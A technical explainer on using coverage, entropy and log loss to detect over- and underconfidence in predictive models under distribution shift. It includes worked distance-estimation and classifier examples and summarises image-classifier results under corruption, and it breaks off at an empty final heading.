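# Detecting over- and under-confidence under distribution shift with coverage, entropy and likelihood

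## What coverage, entropy and likelihood measure

Many predictive models report uncertainty with their predictions. A weather model gives a chance of rain, a driver-assistance system gives a distance with an error margin, and an image classifier assigns a probability to each class. A model is overconfident when its stated uncertainty is too small for the errors that occur, and underconfident when that uncertainty is too large. Developers usually check for both on held-out test data and adjust the model until its stated uncertainty matches its actual errors. The match can later fail under distribution shift, when the model receives data unlike the data used for the check.

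Three measurements help detect over- and under-confidence. Coverage is the share of true outcomes that fall inside the model's stated ranges. Log loss, which is based on likelihood, grows as the model gives less probability to what happened. Entropy measures how spread out the stated probabilities are, and it is the only one of the three that can be computed without knowing the true outcomes.

### A forecast with stated uncertainty

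Suppose a system estimates the distance to the car ahead as 20 m with a standard deviation of 1 m. If the errors follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution, these two numbers determine the probability of every range of distances. This assignment of probabilities to possible outcomes is called the predictive distribution. We can use it to calculate a prediction interval, which is a range meant to contain the true value with a chosen probability, called the nominal level. At a nominal level of 90%, the interval extends 1.645 standard deviations to each side of the estimate, from about 18.4 to 21.6 m.

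A classifier's predictive distribution is a list of class probabilities, such as pedestrian 0.90, cyclist 0.07 and vehicle 0.03, and a prediction set replaces the interval. In *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures*, Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) form the set by adding classes, most probable first, until their probabilities sum to at least the nominal level. At a nominal level of 95%, the set in this example contains pedestrian and cyclist, whose probabilities sum to 0.97.

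No single outcome refutes a forecast of this kind. A true distance of 23 m lies three standard deviations out, and even a faultless Gaussian forecast misses by that much about three times in a thousand. The test has to be a frequency: of all the cases in which the model gave a probability of 0.9, the event should happen in 90%. This is calibration. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, write the condition as

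$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X)] = f(X),$$

where $X$ is the input, $f(X)$ the list of stated probabilities, and $Y$ the outcome, coded as 1 for the class that occurred and 0 for the rest.

A model that predicts the overall frequency of a disease for every patient is perfectly calibrated but useless for diagnosis. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), an early large comparison of methods under shift, makes this point to warn against interpreting calibration figures on their own.

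### Coverage

Let $C_i$ be the interval or set stated for case $i$ and $y_i$ the true outcome. Empirical coverage over $n$ cases is

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{y_i \in C_i\},$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the outcome lies inside and 0 otherwise. For a Gaussian forecast with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$, the 90% version counts how often $|y_i-\mu_i| \le 1.645\,\sigma_i$. Coverage of 70% at a nominal level of 90% means that the intervals are too narrow and the model is overconfident. Coverage of 99% means that they are too wide.

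A classifier's prediction sets grow by whole classes, so the probabilities in a set usually add up to more than the nominal level. For example, if the top class gets 0.99, the 90% set holds at least 0.99 of the probability. A perfectly calibrated classifier therefore usually has coverage above the nominal level, and comparing the two makes it look underconfident. The fair comparison is between coverage and the average sum of probabilities inside the sets.

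A method can also achieve high coverage by giving very wide intervals. For example, an interval from zero to a thousand kilometres always contains the distance to the car ahead. Kompa and colleagues therefore report width alongside coverage, where width is the length of the interval or the number of classes in the set. Between two methods with the same coverage, they prefer the one with the smaller width. As data move away from the training conditions, they want coverage to stay high while width grows.

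The word "coverage" also has an unrelated meaning in the literature. Some systems decline to answer when their confidence is low, and the share of inputs they do answer is often called coverage too. *ShiftGuard* (2026), on image classifiers that abstain, defines coverage as the fraction of predictions accepted. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) uses the word both for that fraction and for the guarantee attached to prediction sets. "Prediction rate" is a clearer name for the share answered. A classifier that answers 70 of 100 images has a prediction rate of 70%, regardless of how often its prediction sets contain the true class.

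### Log loss and proper scores

Coverage records hits and misses and discards the rest. A true distance just outside the interval counts the same as one 50 m away. Log loss keeps the size of the miss. For a classifier it is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the class that occurred, a rule that *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) credits to Good (1952). For a continuous quantity the probability density takes the place of the probability, and for a Gaussian forecast this gives

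$$-\log p(y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2) + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The first term penalises a large stated uncertainty, and the second penalises errors that are large relative to that uncertainty. With natural logarithms, the forecast of 20 m with standard deviation 1 m has a log loss of 0.92 if the true distance is 20 m and 5.42 if it is 23 m. With a standard deviation of 2 m, the loss would be higher in the first case (1.61) and much lower in the second (2.74). In the classifier example, the log loss is 0.11 if the true class is pedestrian and 3.51 if it is vehicle.

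The likelihood of a series of independent outcomes is the product of the probabilities or densities that the model assigned to them. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. Dividing the sum by the number of outcomes and changing its sign gives the mean log loss, which is why many papers call it negative log-likelihood, or NLL.

Log loss is a strictly proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the distribution the outcome is drawn from, and strictly proper if no other report does equally well. For example, if the true probability of rain is 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected log loss of 0.61. Exaggerating to 0.9 raises it to 0.76, and hedging at 0.5 raises it to 0.69.

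The Brier score is another proper rule. It is the squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcome coded as ones and zeros, averaged over classes in the version that Ovadia and colleagues use:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(p_k - \mathbf{1}\{y=k\}\right)^2,$$

for $K$ classes with probabilities $p_k$. It has a ceiling, whereas log loss goes to infinity as the probability of the actual outcome goes to zero. Ovadia and colleagues accordingly list opposite drawbacks: log loss can overemphasise very small probabilities, and the Brier score is insensitive to the probabilities of rare events.

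A rise in log loss does not prove overconfidence. Berta and colleagues restate a known decomposition of the expected value of a proper score, such as log loss, into a calibration error and the uncertainty that would remain after perfectly recalibrating the model's outputs. Fog can raise the remaining uncertainty without raising the calibration error, because distances are harder to estimate in fog however well calibrated the model is.

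### Entropy

Predictive entropy for a classifier is

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k .$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when all $K$ classes are equally probable. Probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 give an entropy of 0.39, compared with a maximum of 1.10 for three classes.

There is a second way to read the formula, and it carries over to continuous quantities. *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules* (2025) defines the entropy of a forecast as the score to be expected if outcomes were drawn from the forecast itself. Every proper scoring rule has an entropy in this sense, and for the log score it is the Shannon entropy above, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), a review, sets out. For a Gaussian forecast, the expected squared error under its own distribution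 is $\sigma^2$. Putting that into the log-loss formula turns the second term into one half:

$$H = \tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2) + \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi e\,\sigma^2).$$

The entropy of a Gaussian forecast depends only on $\sigma$, so it is the stated standard deviation on a logarithmic scale. With a standard deviation of 1 m the entropy is 1.42, and doubling the standard deviation adds 0.69. The value depends on units and can be negative (at 10 cm, still measured in metres, it is −0.88), so only differences between forecasts in the same units are informative. Because entropy is an expected log loss, it can also be compared with the observed log loss.

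Entropy can be computed from the prediction alone, so it can be used before the outcome is known or when no valid outcome exists. Ovadia and colleagues gave classifiers images that belonged to none of the classes they had learned. These images had no correct label, so the researchers looked at entropy and the highest class probability. However, entropy alone cannot show whether the spread of the predicted probabilities is appropriate, because a model can have low entropy both on a clear photograph, where confidence is justified, and on a blurred one that it misreads.

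A predictive distribution can be wide for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the data that the available inputs cannot predict, such as the scatter in a sensor's readings. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge that comes from having too little data about the relation in question, and more data would reduce it. Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on the set-up. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of uncertainty in language models, repeats a standard example in which two classes overlap on one measured feature but separate once a second feature is added, so the apparent noise was missing knowledge. Coverage does not distinguish the two sources because, as Kompa and colleagues note, an interval has to be wide enough for both together.

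### Calibration error and its missing sign

The most common single number for calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the predictions into $M$ bins by confidence (the probability of the predicted class), takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the absolute gaps, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its share of the $N$ cases:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

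Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, give the counterpart for continuous quantities, which is the average absolute difference between coverage and nominal level across several levels.

ECE uses the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy, so it does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. A model with accuracy 0.8 has an ECE of 0.1 whether its confidence is 0.9 or 0.7. A single ECE can also combine both errors (*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, 2024).

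Without the absolute value, the calibration error keeps its sign. If each bin's error is confidence minus accuracy, a positive total means overconfidence. (Seligmann and colleagues subtract in the other order, so their signs are reversed.) For a classifier, the total equals average confidence minus overall accuracy, regardless of how the bins are chosen. Overconfidence in some bins can therefore cancel underconfidence in others. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) offers a check for this. If the size of the signed error is smaller than the ECE, the model is overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others. Seligmann and colleagues found the two nearly equal in most of their experiments, since most models erred in the same direction at almost all confidence levels. Berta and colleagues avoid the cancellation by estimating the overconfident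 and underconfident parts separately, and the two add up to the whole error.

ECE also tends to be too high when data is divided into small groups, because chance alone makes the gap in a bin differ from zero and the absolute value counts every such difference as error. When the correct probability is 0.8 and the forecasts match it, the average gap is about 0.10 with ten forecasts and about 0.01 with a thousand. Berta and colleagues tested estimators on two-class problems with a known calibration error. Most of those fitted on the evaluation data itself, as binned ECE is, overestimated the error in 69 to 98% of trials.

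### Distribution shift and operational context

The calibration data come from a distribution $p$ over inputs $x$ and outcomes $y$, and the data the model is used on come from a distribution $q$ over the same variables. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) describes the usual types of distribution shift.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but their relation to the outcome stays the same: $q(x)\neq p(x)$ while $q(y\mid x)=p(y\mid x)$. An example is a camera tuned on daylight scenes that is then used at night. A model fitted on few dark images can still predict poorly at night, because it may have learned the relation badly for such images.

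In prior probability shift, also called label shift, the frequencies of the outcomes change while each outcome still produces the same kinds of inputs: $q(y)\neq p(y)$ and $q(x\mid y)=p(x\mid y)$. Suppose a diagnostic model is calibrated in a hospital where 10% of patients have a disease, and then moves to a clinic where 2% do. By Bayes' rule, only 42% of the patients to whom it gives a probability of 80% now have the disease.

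Under concept shift, the relation between inputs and labels changes, $q(y\mid x)\neq p(y\mid x)$, while the distribution of inputs stays the same. For example, a new virus variant may make the same symptoms more dangerous. A fixed model's predictive distributions depend only on the inputs, so the distribution of entropies also stays the same, and only coverage and log loss can reveal the shift.

Real changes seldom fit one type of shift. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) studies shifts that combine the first two types, and reports criticism that either assumption alone is too narrow for common tasks. In practice, the circumstances are often easier to name than the type of shift. An operational context is a stated set of conditions under which a model is used, such as night rain for a car's camera, one hospital for a diagnostic model, or the growth phase of an epidemic for a forecast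 of admissions. Ovadia and colleagues mention time of day, season and popular trends as sources of change in the data of online services, and each of these can also define contexts.

Coverage should be measured separately in each context because a good average can hide poor coverage in one of them. Suppose 90% intervals contain the true distance in 93% of 900 daytime scenes and in 63% of 100 night scenes. Coverage over all 1,000 scenes is exactly 90%. Conformal prediction, which sets interval widths from past errors, can have the same problem because its basic guarantee holds on average over all cases. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns that coverage among the cases of interest may be far below the nominal rate.

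Ideally, coverage would be correct for every individual input, but Kompa and colleagues note that no method can guarantee this in general. Checking coverage within each context is a workable compromise, though sample size limits how narrow the contexts can be. At a nominal level of 90%, coverage computed from 100 independent forecasts has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the 63% at night. With 25 forecasts, the standard error is 6 points. Successive frames of one video are not independent, so a thousand of them may hold no more information than a few dozen separate scenes.

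## How the three measurements together show the direction of the error

Coverage shows the direction of an error but tests the predictive distribution at only one level. Log loss uses the whole distribution, but it can rise just because a context is difficult. Subtracting the entropy of the forecasts from their log loss gives a number that is positive when the outcomes are more surprising than the forecasts imply and negative when they are less surprising.

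### Why excess log loss has no direction

Let $f$ be the stated distribution for a case and $g$ the distribution from which the outcome actually comes. The expected log loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim g}[-\log f(Y)] = H(g) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(g\,\|\,f), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(g\,\|\,f) = \mathbb{E}_{Y\sim g}\!\left[\log\frac{g(Y)}{f(Y)}\right].$$

The first part, $H(g)$, is the entropy of the true distribution and the lowest expected log loss any forecast can achieve. The second part is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the extra expected loss from forecasting $f$ when outcomes follow $g$. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) describes it as the expected number of extra bits needed to encode outcomes from $g$ with a code designed for $f$.

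The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Gneiting and Raftery define a counterpart for every proper scoring rule, the expected score that a forecaster loses by reporting $f$ instead of the true distribution $g$. This loss cannot be negative, because under a proper rule no forecast has a better expected score than $g$. The excess therefore measures how wrong a forecast is but not in which direction. For example, if unbiased distance estimates have a stated standard deviation of 1 m but their errors actually have a standard deviation of 2 m, the excess log loss is 0.81. It is also 0.81 if the actual standard deviation is 0.28 m, although the forecast is badly overconfident in the first case and badly underconfident in the second.

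There is also a practical obstacle, because computing the excess requires $H(g)$, which nobody knows outside a simulation.

### Log loss minus entropy

The entropy of the stated distribution, $H(f)$, is available for every forecast. It is the log loss to expect if outcomes really followed $f$. Subtracting it from the expected log loss gives

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{Y\sim g}[-\log f(Y)] - H(f) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(g\,\|\,f) + \bigl[H(g) - H(f)\bigr].$$

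If the forecast is right, both terms are zero and so is $\Delta$. If outcomes are more spread out than forecast, $H(g)$ exceeds $H(f)$, so both terms and $\Delta$ are positive. If outcomes are less spread out than forecast, the bracketed term is negative and offsets some or all of the divergence. For Gaussian forecasts that are wrong only in their spread, the bracketed term is larger in magnitude than the divergence, so $\Delta$ is negative. With real data, one computes the log loss of each outcome, subtracts the entropy of its forecast, and averages over the cases in a context.

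Economists and engineers arrived at this quantity separately. In *Score-based calibration testing for multivariate forecast distributions*, Knüppel, Krüger and Pohle (2022) call the comparison an entropy test and describe a forecaster with a positive $\Delta$ as overconfident "in an 'average' sense". They recommend plotting the difference over time, which can reveal separate periods of over- and underconfidence. A t-test shows whether the average difference is further from zero than chance would explain, provided its standard error allows for dependence between successive forecasts. In *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Sumler, Devlin and colleagues (2025) started from a consistency check used in target tracking and extended it to classifiers. *Set Learning for Accurate and Calibrated Models* (2023) used the absolute difference between log loss and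 entropy as a measure of excess confidence, which discards the sign. For language models, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) compare the entropy of generated text with the log loss on human text in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*.

When a predictive distribution has no simple formula for its entropy, Knüppel and colleagues draw many values from the forecast, compute the log loss as if each value had occurred, and average the results. If the forecast consists only of samples and has no density, they replace log loss with the energy score, a proper scoring rule based on distances between the samples and the outcome.

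The sign of the difference can depend on the scoring rule. Knüppel and colleagues give the example of a normally distributed outcome and a t-distributed forecast with the correct mean and variance but heavier tails. Under the log score, this forecast is overconfident, because the normal has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given variance, which makes both terms in the formula for $\Delta$ positive. Under the Dawid-Sebastiani score, which uses only the forecast's mean and variance, it is neither over- nor underconfident.

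### Three contexts with the same stated uncertainty

Subtracting the entropy of a Gaussian forecast from its log loss cancels the logarithms, and the average over $n$ cases is

$$\Delta = \frac12\left[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{y_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2 - 1\right].$$

A standardised error is an error divided by its stated standard deviation. The mean square of these errors should be 1, and $\Delta$ is half the amount by which it exceeds 1. This formula requires Gaussian forecasts, but the errors can follow any distribution with a finite variance. *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions on the reliability* (2024) points out that testing the log loss is therefore the same as testing the mean squared standardised error for a given set of stated uncertainties. When a forecast covers several quantities jointly, the number of quantities replaces the 1.

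Suppose the distance estimator from the previous section always outputs a standard deviation of 1 m. The actual standard deviation of its errors is 1 m in clear daylight, 2 m in night rain, and 0.5 m in slow traffic at close range. The estimator is unbiased in all three contexts.

| | Clear daylight | Night rain | Close range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated standard deviation | 1 m | 1 m | 1 m |
| True standard deviation of errors | 1 m | 2 m | 0.5 m |
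| Coverage of 90% intervals | 90.0% | 58.9% | 99.9% |
| Entropy | 1.419 | 1.419 | 1.419 |
| Log loss | 1.419 | 2.919 | 1.044 |
| Lowest possible expected log loss | 1.419 | 2.112 | 0.726 |
| Excess log loss | 0 | 0.807 | 0.318 |
| Log loss minus entropy | 0 | +1.500 | −0.375 |

Entropy is the same in all three contexts, so an operator who monitored it alone would have no warning of the overconfidence in night rain.

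Raw log loss is lowest at close range, where the model is underconfident, even though its forecasts are perfect in daylight. Small errors reduce the loss even when the intervals are much too wide. Raw log loss should therefore not be compared across contexts of different difficulty. Gneiting and Raftery also warn against such comparisons, because the scores mix the predictability of the situations with the quality of the forecasts. Meteorologists often address this with skill scores, which rescale a score so that a reference forecast, such as the historical record for that date, gets 0 and a perfect forecast gets 1. Gneiting and Raftery note that skill scores are generally improper, so a forecaster may get a better score by misstating the probabilities.

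Log loss minus entropy should not be used to rank models either. Making a model's forecasts less certain can always lower it, and a value of zero only means that the outcomes are about as surprising as the forecasts imply.

With Gaussian forecasts, $\Delta$ also has a lower limit of −0.5 but no upper limit. Errors twice as large as stated give +1.5, errors half as large give −0.375, and errors a tenth as large give −0.495. Coverage at a nominal 90% is similarly asymmetric, since it can rise by at most 10 percentage points but can fall by 90. The square root of the mean squared standardised error is easier to interpret when a model is underconfident. For unbiased errors, it is the ratio of true to stated standard deviation. Its value is 2 in night rain and 0.5 at close range.

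### Classifiers with two classes

Consider all cases in which a two-class model states the same confidence $c$, above 0.5, and let $a$ be its accuracy on them. A correct prediction has a log loss of $-\log c$ and a wrong one has a log loss of $-\log(1-c)$. After subtraction of the entropy, a correct prediction contributes $-(1-c)\log\frac{c}{1-c}$ and a wrong one contributes $c\log\frac{c}{1-c}$. Averaging the two in the proportions $a$ and $1-a$ gives

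$$\Delta = (c-a)\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

The first factor is the signed calibration error, confidence minus accuracy, and the second is a positive weight. At a confidence of 0.9, the weight is 2.20, so the product is +0.44 if accuracy is 0.7 and −0.15 if accuracy is 0.97.

The weight rises with confidence, from 0.41 at a confidence of 0.6 to 4.60 at 0.99. As a result, $\Delta$ can be positive when the ordinary signed calibration error is zero. For example, if half of a model's predictions have confidence 0.6 and accuracy 0.70, and the other half have confidence 0.99 and accuracy 0.89, average confidence equals average accuracy. But $\Delta$ is +0.21, because the overconfidence at 0.99 gets more weight than the underconfidence at 0.6. Sumler and colleagues regard this as an advantage because, they argue, overconfidence is more dangerous, for instance in a system that decides whether a plane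 can land safely.

Underconfidence produces much weaker readings than overconfidence. A single two-class prediction cannot contribute less than about −0.2785 to the difference, and it reaches that minimum when it is correct with confidence 0.78. Sumler and colleagues' evaluation of a classifier for cat and dog photographs came close to this limit in one case. When the stated probability of one class was between 0.7 and 0.8, that class occurred 21 percentage points more often than stated, and the difference was −0.278.

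The weight falls to zero at a confidence of 0.5. A model with confidence 0.55 and accuracy 0.95 is severely underconfident, but its $\Delta$ is only −0.08. The same problem occurs with any number of classes. If a classifier gives equal probability to all $K$ classes, its log loss and entropy both equal $\log K$, whatever the true labels are. A shift that makes the probabilities almost equal can therefore leave $\Delta$ near zero even if the top class is still nearly always correct. Comparing confidence with accuracy reveals this underconfidence.

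The comparison of stated probability with observed frequency has to use the class the model favours. Sumler and colleagues sorted a comment classifier's predictions by the stated probability of one fixed class. In the lowest bin, that class occurred 3.8 points more often than stated, and in the highest bin, 4.4 points less often. Both gaps indicate overconfidence, but they have opposite signs and largely cancel in the signed total, which was −0.005. The ECE was 0.046, and log loss minus entropy was +0.16.

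Berta and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring every gap from the side of the favoured class. Let $s$ be +1 if the stated probability $f(X)$ of class 1 is above one half and −1 if it is below, and let $C$ be the actual frequency of class 1 among cases with that stated probability. The overconfident part of the calibration error is then

$$\mathrm{CE}^{+} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\max\{s\,(f(X)-C),\,0\}\bigr],$$

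and the underconfident part has $C-f(X)$ in place of $f(X)-C$. In the example with confidences 0.6 and 0.99, each part is 0.05, whereas the signed error is zero.

### How pooling contexts hides both errors

Now return to the distance estimator and suppose that an evaluator combines night rain and close range in one test set, with 24% of cases from night rain and 76% from close range. Coverage of the 90% intervals is then

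$$0.24 \times 58.9\% + 0.76 \times 99.9\% \approx 90\%.$$

The intervals are much too narrow in one context and much too wide in the other, yet the overall coverage is correct. Log loss minus entropy does little to reveal these errors, because it is only +0.075 for the same mixture. When 20% of cases come from night rain, the difference is exactly zero and coverage is 91.7%.

Coverage at other nominal levels does show the miscalibration. In the mixture with 24% night rain, the 50% intervals contain 69% of outcomes, so too many outcomes lie close to the estimate. The 99% intervals contain only 95%, so too many also lie far from it.

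Knüppel and colleagues have a graphical check that works the same way. For each case, they simulate outcomes from the forecast and calculate the share whose log loss is no higher than the actual outcome's. Across many cases, these shares should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. An excess at both ends means performance is often much better or much worse than the forecasts imply, even if it matches them on average. With Gaussian forecasts, where log loss grows with the size of the error, the method amounts to checking coverage at every nominal level. Neither check identifies the context in which the model is overconfident, so the evaluator has to split the data to find it.

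An even spread does not prove calibration either. Weather services run several simulations, called an ensemble, and plot a rank histogram, which counts how often the observation falls in each position among the sorted ensemble members. *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001) shows that unreliable ensembles can produce a flat histogram. A well-known construction mixes three faulty forecasts in equal shares. If the true standard deviation is 1, the first forecast is centred 0.5 too low, the second is centred 0.5 too high, and the third has a standard deviation of 1.3. Together, their 90% intervals cover 89.4% of observations, and their log loss minus entropy is +0.015.

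### Bias and spread

A positive difference shows that the errors are too large for the stated uncertainty, but not why. Suppose that in a fourth context the estimator's readings are too far by a constant 1.73 m, plus random scatter of 1 m, as stated. The mean squared standardised error is $1.73^2 + 1^2 = 4$, as in night rain, and log loss minus entropy is again +1.5. In this example, coverage distinguishes the two contexts, since it is 46.5% with the constant offset and 58.9% with the doubled scatter. The direction of the misses also differs. With the offset, almost all fall on one side of the interval, while in night rain they divide equally between the two sides.

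The mean standardised error separates the two contexts most directly, with a magnitude of 1.73 with the offset and zero in night rain. The variance of the standardised errors also separates them because it removes the mean before squaring. It is 1 with the offset and 4 in night rain. *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions on the reliability* recommends testing with the mean square rather than the variance if the stated uncertainty is supposed to cover bias as well, especially when the data are split into subsets. Reporting both the mean square and the variance keeps the two contexts distinguishable. Wider intervals would restore coverage in the biased context, but subtracting the 1.73 m offset would restore it without widening them.

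Bias can also hide stated uncertainty that is larger than the random scatter. If the stated uncertainty is 1 m, the offset is 0.6 m and the random scatter is 0.8 m, the mean squared standardised error is $0.36 + 0.64 = 1$. Log loss minus entropy is then zero and the 90% intervals cover 90.2% of outcomes, so only the mean error shows the offset. The stated 1 m matches the typical size of the errors, but a model that removed the offset could state 0.8 m, and its log loss would be 0.22 lower.

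The mean error may not reveal an offset that varies within a context. If half the cases read 1.73 m too far and half 1.73 m too near, the offsets average to zero, but the variance of the standardised errors is 4, which makes the stated spread look too small. Forecasters commonly take a U-shaped rank histogram, where observations pile up at both ends, as a sign that the ensemble varies too little. The 2001 paper on rank histograms similarly warns that this shape can also come from a bias that changes with conditions. Splitting the context further, for example by distance or by camera, separates the two explanations.

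### Extreme errors, single levels and imperfect references

One very large error can determine the average log loss. Replacing one error among 1,000 calibrated Gaussian forecasts with an error of 30 stated standard deviations adds about 0.9 to the mean squared standardised error and 0.45 to log loss minus entropy, but changes coverage by at most 0.1 percentage points. An error that large might occur if the estimator measured the distance to the wrong car. The average can even be infinite, as *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data* (2018) notes, when a forecast consists of simulated counts and the count that occurs appears in none of the simulations.

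Heavy tails also make it harder to test reliably whether the mean square of the standardised errors equals 1. *On the good reliability of an interval-based metric to validate prediction uncertainty* (2024) considers 33 datasets of predicted material properties. Only about half allowed a reliable test, because the sizes of the standardised errors were so skewed. For large datasets, the paper recommends testing coverage instead, based on an argument about the 95% level. For t-distributions with more than three degrees of freedom, the interval that holds 95% of the errors extends about two standard deviations to each side, nearly the same as for a normal distribution. A 95% coverage test therefore correctly shows whether the stated standard deviation is right, even with these heavier tails.

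For the same reason, such a test gives almost no information about the tails or about how outcomes are spread inside the intervals. If rare large errors matter, an evaluator should also check coverage at a high level such as 99% and inspect the largest standardised errors individually.

Both measurements also assume that the reference values are accurate. If the instrument that supplies the "true" distance has an independent error of 0.5 m, a perfectly calibrated estimator with a standard deviation of 1 m appears to have a coverage of 85.9% and a log loss minus entropy of +0.125. A context with poor reference measurements therefore looks like one in which the model is overconfident, which is why the rank-histogram paper advises accounting for errors in the observations.

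### Reading the measurements together

The table below lists the combinations for one context. "Entropy" means average entropy relative to the average on the calibration data. For classifiers, coverage is "as stated" when it equals the average total probability that the model assigns to the labels in its prediction sets.

| Coverage | Log loss minus entropy | Entropy | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
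| As stated | Near zero | Unchanged | No sign of miscalibration on average; opposite errors may cancel |
| As stated | Near zero | Higher | A harder context, with stated uncertainty that has grown to match |
| Too low | Positive | Unchanged | Overconfident: errors have grown, or a bias has appeared, and stated uncertainty has not responded |
| Too low | Positive | Higher | Overconfident: stated uncertainty has grown too little |
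| Too low | Positive | Lower | Overconfident: stated uncertainty has shrunk without a matching fall in errors |
| Too high | Negative | Unchanged | Underconfident: errors have become smaller and stated uncertainty has not |
| Too high | Negative | Higher | Underconfident: stated uncertainty has grown too much |
| As stated or too high | Clearly positive | Any | A few extreme errors among otherwise adequate or wide intervals |
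| Too low | Near zero or negative | Any | Many very small errors and a minority of moderate misses; possibly two contexts in one |
| Unknown | Unknown | Changed | The inputs or the model have changed; the direction of any error is unknown until outcomes arrive |

Coverage can disagree with log loss minus entropy, as it does in some rows of the table, because coverage counts misses while log loss minus entropy averages squared errors. For instance, if 30% of standardised errors are 1.7 in size and the rest are close to zero, the 90% intervals cover only 70% of outcomes, but log loss minus entropy is −0.07. The model is then overconfident for some inputs and underconfident for others, and neither number alone shows this.

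## Image classifiers under increasing corruption

Researchers can blur a photograph or add noise or simulated fog at different strengths without changing its correct label, so they can still compute coverage and log loss at each strength. Each corruption at each strength serves as a separate operational context, which makes image classification convenient for studying how calibration fails as conditions get worse.

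### Log loss and calibration error as images degrade

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues applied 16 types of corruption, such as Gaussian blur, to the test images of two standard datasets, using five intensities of each type. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet contains larger ones in a thousand classes. The classifiers were residual networks, a common design for image recognition. They had 20 layers for CIFAR-10 and 50 for ImageNet, and are small by current standards.

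The study compared the plain network with several methods meant to improve its uncertainty estimates. Temperature scaling divided the network's logits by a number fitted on clean validation images. Dropout averaged the predictions from 128 passes, each with random parts of the network switched off. The deep ensemble averaged the predictions of ten separately trained networks. Stochastic variational inference replaced the network's fixed weights with distributions over possible weights. Two other methods reduced computation by applying dropout or variational inference only to the last layer.

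The table gives the median and the upper quartile over the corrupted test sets for four of the methods. (For log loss on CIFAR-10, the published table appears to have the labels of the upper and lower quartiles the wrong way round.)

| Method | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-10 log loss | ImageNet ECE | ImageNet log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.127 / 0.288 | 1.12 / 2.36 | 0.102 / 0.164 | 2.91 / 4.31 |
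| Temperature scaling | 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.87 / 1.69 | 0.072 / 0.129 | 2.84 / 4.19 |
| Dropout | 0.034 / 0.174 | 0.77 / 1.68 | 0.043 / 0.109 | 3.05 / 4.57 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.65 / 1.54 | 0.032 / 0.053 | 2.45 / 3.66 |

Temperature scaling worked well on clean and lightly corrupted images, but its ECE on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.022 at the lower quartile to 0.180 at the upper quartile. Ensembles stayed better calibrated, especially on ImageNet. Single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or strong corruption, so size alone does not explain the ensembles' advantage. Five members gave most of the benefit.

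The proper scores sometimes disagree. A classifier that gives equal probability to all ten CIFAR-10 classes has a log loss of 2.30, and the plain network did worse than that on a quarter of the corrupted test sets. Yet the upper quartile of its Brier score was 0.75, well below the 0.90 for equal probabilities (both summed over the classes). The network still had useful information about these images, but it gave some true classes such tiny probabilities that its log loss rose above 2.30.

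The metrics also conflict for dropout on ImageNet, but in a different way. Dropout's median ECE was less than half the plain network's, while its log loss and Brier score were both slightly worse. Its confidence matched its accuracy more closely, but its predictions were less informative about the true class.

### Why one temperature does not fit two contexts

Temperature scaling converts a classifier's raw scores $z_k$ into probabilities by

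$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)},$$

where $T$ is the fitted number. Suppose that a two-class model has a confidence of 0.99 on many clean images and that the fitted temperature is 1.5. The confidence becomes 0.955. If fog then lowers accuracy on such predictions to 60% while the raw scores stay the same, $T$ would have to be about 11. A temperature fitted on clean images gives no information about the second value.

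Temperature scaling can even worsen calibration under shift. If a model is underconfident on clean data, the fitted temperature is below 1 and makes all its probabilities more extreme, which worsens any overconfidence that appears under shift. Ovadia and colleagues tested temperature scaling on a dataset of online advertisements, where they simulated shift by randomly replacing categories. It raised the median log loss from 0.79 to 0.83 and the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113.

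### Prediction sets that widen too little

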